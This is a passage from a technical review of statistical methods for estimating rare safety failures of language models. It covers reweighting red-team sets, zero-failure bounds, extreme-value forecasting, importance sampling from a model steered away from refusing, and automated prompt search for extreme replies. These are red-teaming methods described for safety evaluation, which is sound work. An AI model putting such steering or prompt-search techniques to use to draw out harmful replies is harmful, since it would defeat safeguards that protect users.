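No published study seems to have reweighted a red-team set to match a provider's traffic and compared the result with the failure rate measured in that traffic. Yu and colleagues weighted refusal rates by how common each kind of request was in WildChat, but they had no measured rate to check their totals against. The closest tests concern harmfulness ratings, typing corrections, and model rankings.

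Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, used two collections of real conversations with chatbots. In DICES, people had rated 300 conversations for harmfulness from 1 to 4. The researchers estimated the average rating for conversations with several types of harm, using a sample drawn largely from conversations with only one type. They also changed the mix of raters and hid some of the ratings. In PRISM, they used GPT-5's helpfulness ratings in place of human ones. Because they had the hidden ratings, they could calculate each method's error.

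| Method | Average error, harmfulness (1–4) | 95% intervals containing the true value | Average error, helpfulness (1–100) | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.10 | 0% | 1.30 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0.17 | 7% | 25.49 | 0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.06 | 1% | 1.03 | 0% |
| Doubly robust | 0.02 | 86% | 0.46 | 93% |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction on both collections. Text has so many features that estimated weights can vary greatly, and a few large weights can dominate the average. The doubly robust method in the table avoided some of this problem by learning each weight directly instead of dividing one estimate by another. A version that divided the estimates was less accurate on both collections.

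These results are a good reason not to rely on weights from a text classifier alone. They are weaker evidence on whether the doubly robust method could correct a red-team set, because the machine ratings in the main tests were the true ratings with errors added. The estimation errors to be corrected were also tiny compared with the gap between curated and deployed failure rates.

In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Google (2025) reweighted test sentences to predict how often people would accept a model's corrections to their typing. They scored each sentence with two small language models, one trained on public text and the other trained further on users' typing under privacy protections. They gave larger weights to sentences to which the second model assigned relatively higher probability. They tuned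 the weights on live results from real users for ten models and checked them on five others.

Reweighting reduced the squared prediction error on the five new models by about 40%, but the error varied so much between models that the reduction could easily be due to chance. An older rule, which kept some sentences and discarded the rest, made the error much larger. The reweighting method also limited weights to between 0.01 and 2, a 200-fold range, but the invented red-team set needs a 2,400-fold range. Still, the method shows how a developer could estimate weights without letting evaluators read users' messages.

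A developer who only needs to rank models correctly could choose weights that reproduce a known ranking. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this with general benchmarks and preferences simulated by reward models, which score how good a response is. On one measure of helpfulness, weights derived from smaller models ordered 78% of pairs of large models correctly, compared with 54% without weights. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, far more than a developer with a few releases a year has. It also doesn't produce a failure rate, because weights that rank models correctly need not match how common each request is.

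### Building a set for later reweighting

Curators can make the reweighted estimate far more precise by dividing the same number of prompts differently among the strata. The estimate is most precise when each stratum's number of prompts is proportional to *p*√(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *p* is its share of traffic and *f* its failure rate. Curators don't know *f* in advance, but they can estimate it roughly from the previous model's results. The table applies this division to the invented set, still assuming that the model never fails on ordinary requests.

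| Wrapped prompts | Plain harmful prompts | Borderline prompts | Standard error per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 150 | 50 | 27 |
| 400 | 150 | 450 | 11 |
| 34 | 261 | 705 | 8.5 |

The last division, with only 34 attacks, would be a poor red-team set. The middle one seems best for a developer who wants both estimates. It keeps half the attacks, so the standard error of the attack success rate rises only from 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points, while the deployment estimate becomes about two and a half times as precise.

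Curators should also record how likely each prompt was to enter the set. The developer couldn't estimate the failure rate of the earlier pool of 10,000 prompts from only the 580 that failed. Suppose the developer had also kept a random one in 20 of the prompts that passed, or 471 more. On the rerun, about 164 of the 580 and 21 of the 471 would fail. Each of those 21 represents 20 prompts in the pool, so the estimated total is about 580 failures in 10,000, which is the correct rate of 5.8%.

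OpenAI has both production traffic and Challenging Prompts, so it is well placed to test reweighting for safety. But weighting those prompts by topic wouldn't be enough, because within each topic OpenAI chose the ones on which a model had failed. OpenAI would also need to know how likely each prompt was to be selected. Even then, reweighting would leave four models' extremism scores at 0.0%.

Evaluators should use the same labelling method to assign prompts and logged requests to strata. If a classifier mistook 1% of ordinary requests for borderline ones, the borderline share would appear to be about 4% instead of 3%, and the estimated failures from borderline requests would rise from 12 to 16 per 100,000 requests. The seed prompt and the attack should have separate labels, so that an evaluator can update the share of one attack without rebuilding the whole set.

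Outsiders can reweight published results only if developers report the number of prompts and failures in each stratum. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with both exact counts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark developers publish usage weights and descriptions of their prompts, along with deployment-weighted scores for a few typical settings. It also proposes a separate score for rare, serious failures, so that a low average can't hide them.

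## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Reweighting can't reveal a failure that never occurs in the test, because zero failures multiplied by any weight is still zero. But a test with no failures still limits how common the failure can be. If a model fails on a share *p* of independent prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. This bound applies only to the kind of prompts in the test.

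### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing how likely it would be at two failure rates, an unacceptable one, *p*₁, and a lower, acceptable one, *p*₀:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

The rarer a failure is, the less we learn from not seeing it in a test of a given size. With 520 prompts, a result of no failures is nearly 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

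The table gives Kaur's figures for four failure rates. The last column shows how many prompts must be tested without a failure for the result to favour half the stated rate over the full rate by ten to one.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failures | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for ten-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
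| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A developer needs stronger evidence when a mistake would be worse. Suppose the developer thinks the two rates are equally likely and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The evidence should then favour the lower rate by at least 100 to one. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

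Kaur assumes that 100,000 prompts is the largest feasible benchmark. Finding no failures in a benchmark of that size less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate if the unacceptable rate is below about one in 70,000. The 100,000 limit is a guess about budgets. Williams and colleagues have already judged about 700,000 replies from one model, but a sample seven times larger only extends the test to failures seven times as rare.

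### Why a million conversations may not be enough

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has a 90% chance of containing no such failures. The developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

A single appearance might not be enough for an audit to notice a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues relied on at least ten in theirs. The calculation they used to set their detection threshold implies that finding a one-in-10-million failure would take about 200 million conversations. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of these failures daily.

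Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which failure is more likely and then correcting for the oversampling. That would help if the old conversations contained requests that trigger the failure. If a new feature made the failure possible, those conversations might not contain any.

A failure can be rare because few people send the request that causes it, or because the model seldom gives a harmful reply to a common request. The rate of harmful replies in production is the same whether one request in 10 million always draws one or every request has a one-in-10-million chance of drawing one. Evaluators need different methods to find these two kinds of failure.

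### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that draws a safe reply in a test may still have some chance of drawing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. They first estimate each test query's failure probability, *p*, and convert it to a score that rises with *p*:

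ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line among the highest scores:

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1 ÷ *n* gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed:

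*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

Their paper prints a minus sign before *b*, apparently by mistake. The last step turns the score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

Suppose 1 in 100 test queries has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who drew one reply to each of 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures.

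This method addresses rare requests. It can also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* queries gets one reply. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the reply to query *i* is a failure, this chance is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ). Jones and colleagues found that it can be high even when no single query is very risky.

They tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value forecasts.

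Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually informative but sometimes fails badly, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which forecasts were badly wrong. With more test queries, the average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude at 100 queries to 1.3 at 1,000.

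To save computation, these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew up to 500 replies to each query and searched them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But a few hundred replies can't measure probabilities far below 1%, which limited how large the errors could be.

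The forecast assumes that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by splitting one pool of queries at random. If a developer applied the method to a curated set, the method would forecast the worst result in a larger set curated the same way, not in deployment.

### When the worst queries don't follow the line

Even a fair sample of deployment requests can give a misleading forecast if it is too small to include the most dangerous kind. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. If the test includes none, the straight line describes only the safer requests, and the forecast will be too low.

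Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found errors in this direction on real prompts. They measured the probability that a model's reply to a WildChat prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

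Even when no kind of request is missing, the forecast will be too low if risk rises faster than a straight line among the highest scores. Random variation in the top few test scores usually raises the forecast, which may be why most of the errors Jones and colleagues found were overestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest queries follow the line more closely. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the median reduction for one small model was 3.3-fold. A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse, so the method blocks training updates that would raise a prompt's risk.

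### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Jones and colleagues' method requires a failure probability for every test query, but measuring a very small probability directly takes thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They draw replies from a less safe version of the model that often produces harmful ones, then weight each reply by how likely the original model would have been to write it. These weights apply to replies, unlike the weights used to match a curated set to deployment, which apply to requests.

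For *k* replies to one request, the estimate is

failure probability ≈ (1 ÷ *k*) Σ [*P*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *U*(*x*ᵢ)] *h*(*x*ᵢ)

where *P*(*x*ᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing reply *x*ᵢ, *U*(*x*ᵢ) is the less safe version's probability of writing it, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model replies harmfully to a request once in 10,000 tries, while the less safe version does so 30% of the time and makes every harmful reply 3,000 times as likely. Among 500 replies from the less safe version, about 150 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/3,000 of a failure, so together they count as about 0.05 failures, and the estimated failure rate for the original model is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who drew 500 replies from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

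Angell and colleagues create the less safe version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. For the harmful requests, they steered the model away from refusing by using a pattern associated with refusal. To keep the replies close to what the original model might write, they can blend the two models' word probabilities or let the original model take over after the first few words. On StrongREJECT requests and on tests of flattery and invented facts, the method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling and produced matching estimates. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

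The less safe version must fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original has two ways of answering a dangerous request, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The less safe version gives the first answer 40% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 tries. A sample of 500 will almost always miss the second answer, so the estimate will be about half the true probability. About once in 200 samples, the second answer will appear and count as five failures, making the estimate roughly 100 times too high. The method is still right on average, but a single run will probably give too low an estimate.

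Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 directly sampled replies per request, too few to confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. They also report some much smaller probabilities that are plausible but untested, including the one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 mentioned earlier.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much smaller probabilities and checked their estimates at that scale. They trained a copy of the model to produce a rare event more often, while penalising it for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, this took less than 1/800 of the computation that direct sampling would need, even including training. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the typical 95% error range was a factor of about 15 either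 way, using 128 replies per estimate.

Those events were much simpler than harmful replies. In the main tests, the event was one particular token (a word or part of a word) appearing in a short text from one of two small models. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities separately. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the largest reduction in computation fell to 11-fold. A harmful reply can take many more forms than three tokens in any order, so the 800-fold reduction may not hold in safety testing.

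Importance sampling over replies estimates the probability of a rare output to a single request, so it needs no assumption about the deployment distribution. An evaluator who wants a deployment rate must still choose representative requests and average over them. The methods described here also need access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom have for commercial models.

Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a forecast for unseen requests and found that it worked well. They randomly split their rewordings of the StrongREJECT requests, using 30% for testing and 70% to stand in for deployment. If the split ignored which request each rewording came from, nearly every "unseen" request was a new wording of one already in the test. Responses to new wordings are easier to predict than responses to a new kind of request.

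### Finding rare prompts without access to the weights

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's replies. It works in stages:

1. The evaluator draws random numbers and uses a small open model's vocabulary to turn them into 1,000 prompts. This procedure defines how likely each possible prompt is.
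2. The evaluator sends the prompts to the model under test, scores how severe each reply is, and keeps the prompts behind the worst 100.
3. Small changes to the random numbers behind those prompts produce 900 new ones. The evaluator keeps a new prompt only if its reply is at least as severe as the current cut-off, and otherwise reuses the previous one.
4. The evaluator repeats the selection until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target severity.

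Each selection keeps a tenth of the prompts, so the estimated probability is 0.1 raised to the number of completed selections, times the share of the final sample that reaches the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The three selections had cut-offs of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final sample reached 20,000. The estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. It took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such reply.

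RareTrap addresses rare requests. In the tests, the open models always chose the most likely next token, so only the prompt could change the result. The commercial models kept their usual randomness, so the estimates for them also include some chance variation in the replies.

The prompts in RareTrap are strings of tokens that the procedure assembles, not requests that anyone wrote. They don't come from the deployment distribution, and RareTrap doesn't assume that they do. Using a different small model to build the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of how often a failure occurs in deployment. The estimates are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

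Eshra and colleagues measured only excessive length and repetition, whose scores rise gradually towards the target. Harmful compliance may not have such a score, because if nearly every reply is a plain refusal, an evaluator has little basis for deciding which prompts are closest to success. Eshra and colleagues also checked RareTrap against direct sampling in only four cases, and they do not claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

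An evaluator who has a realistic set of requests could search it for rare failures instead. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of trials to learn which kinds of input tend to cause failures, then samples those kinds more heavily and corrects the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. The aim is to distinguish a model that is 99.9% reliable, and would fail 1,000 times in a million requests, from one that is 99.999% reliable and would fail ten times. The corrected rate applies to the distribution of requests the evaluator started with, so it predicts the failure rate in deployment only if that distribution is representative of deployment.

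### Severe harms that few people seek

A model's failure rate in production can be very low even if it always complies with the most dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 10 million seeks help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, and the model always provides it. In the invented example, this would raise the deployed rate from 28 to 28.01 failures per 100,000 requests. That difference would be too small to detect in any realistic sample of traffic, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would provide such help about 100 times a day.

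Testing the dangerous requests directly takes far fewer requests than sampling traffic at random. If a model handles 299 representative dangerous requests without a failure, its failure rate on such requests is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Multiplying that 1% by the dangerous requests' share of traffic gives an upper bound of one such failure per billion requests overall. To establish the same bound from a random sample of traffic, an evaluator would need about three billion requests without a failure.

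A curated set can therefore give a much tighter upper bound on the rate of a rare harm than production traffic can. The bound depends on knowing what share of real requests are dangerous, which is largely unmeasured, and on testing requests at least as hard as the real ones. It also covers only the chance of harm from a single request, not from repeated attempts by the same person.

Even a bound of one in a billion may not be reassuring, because at a billion requests a day it still allows about one harmful answer daily. For a harm this severe, the developer needs to know how many people are seeking it and how likely each is to succeed, and neither number depends on how much harmless traffic the service carries.
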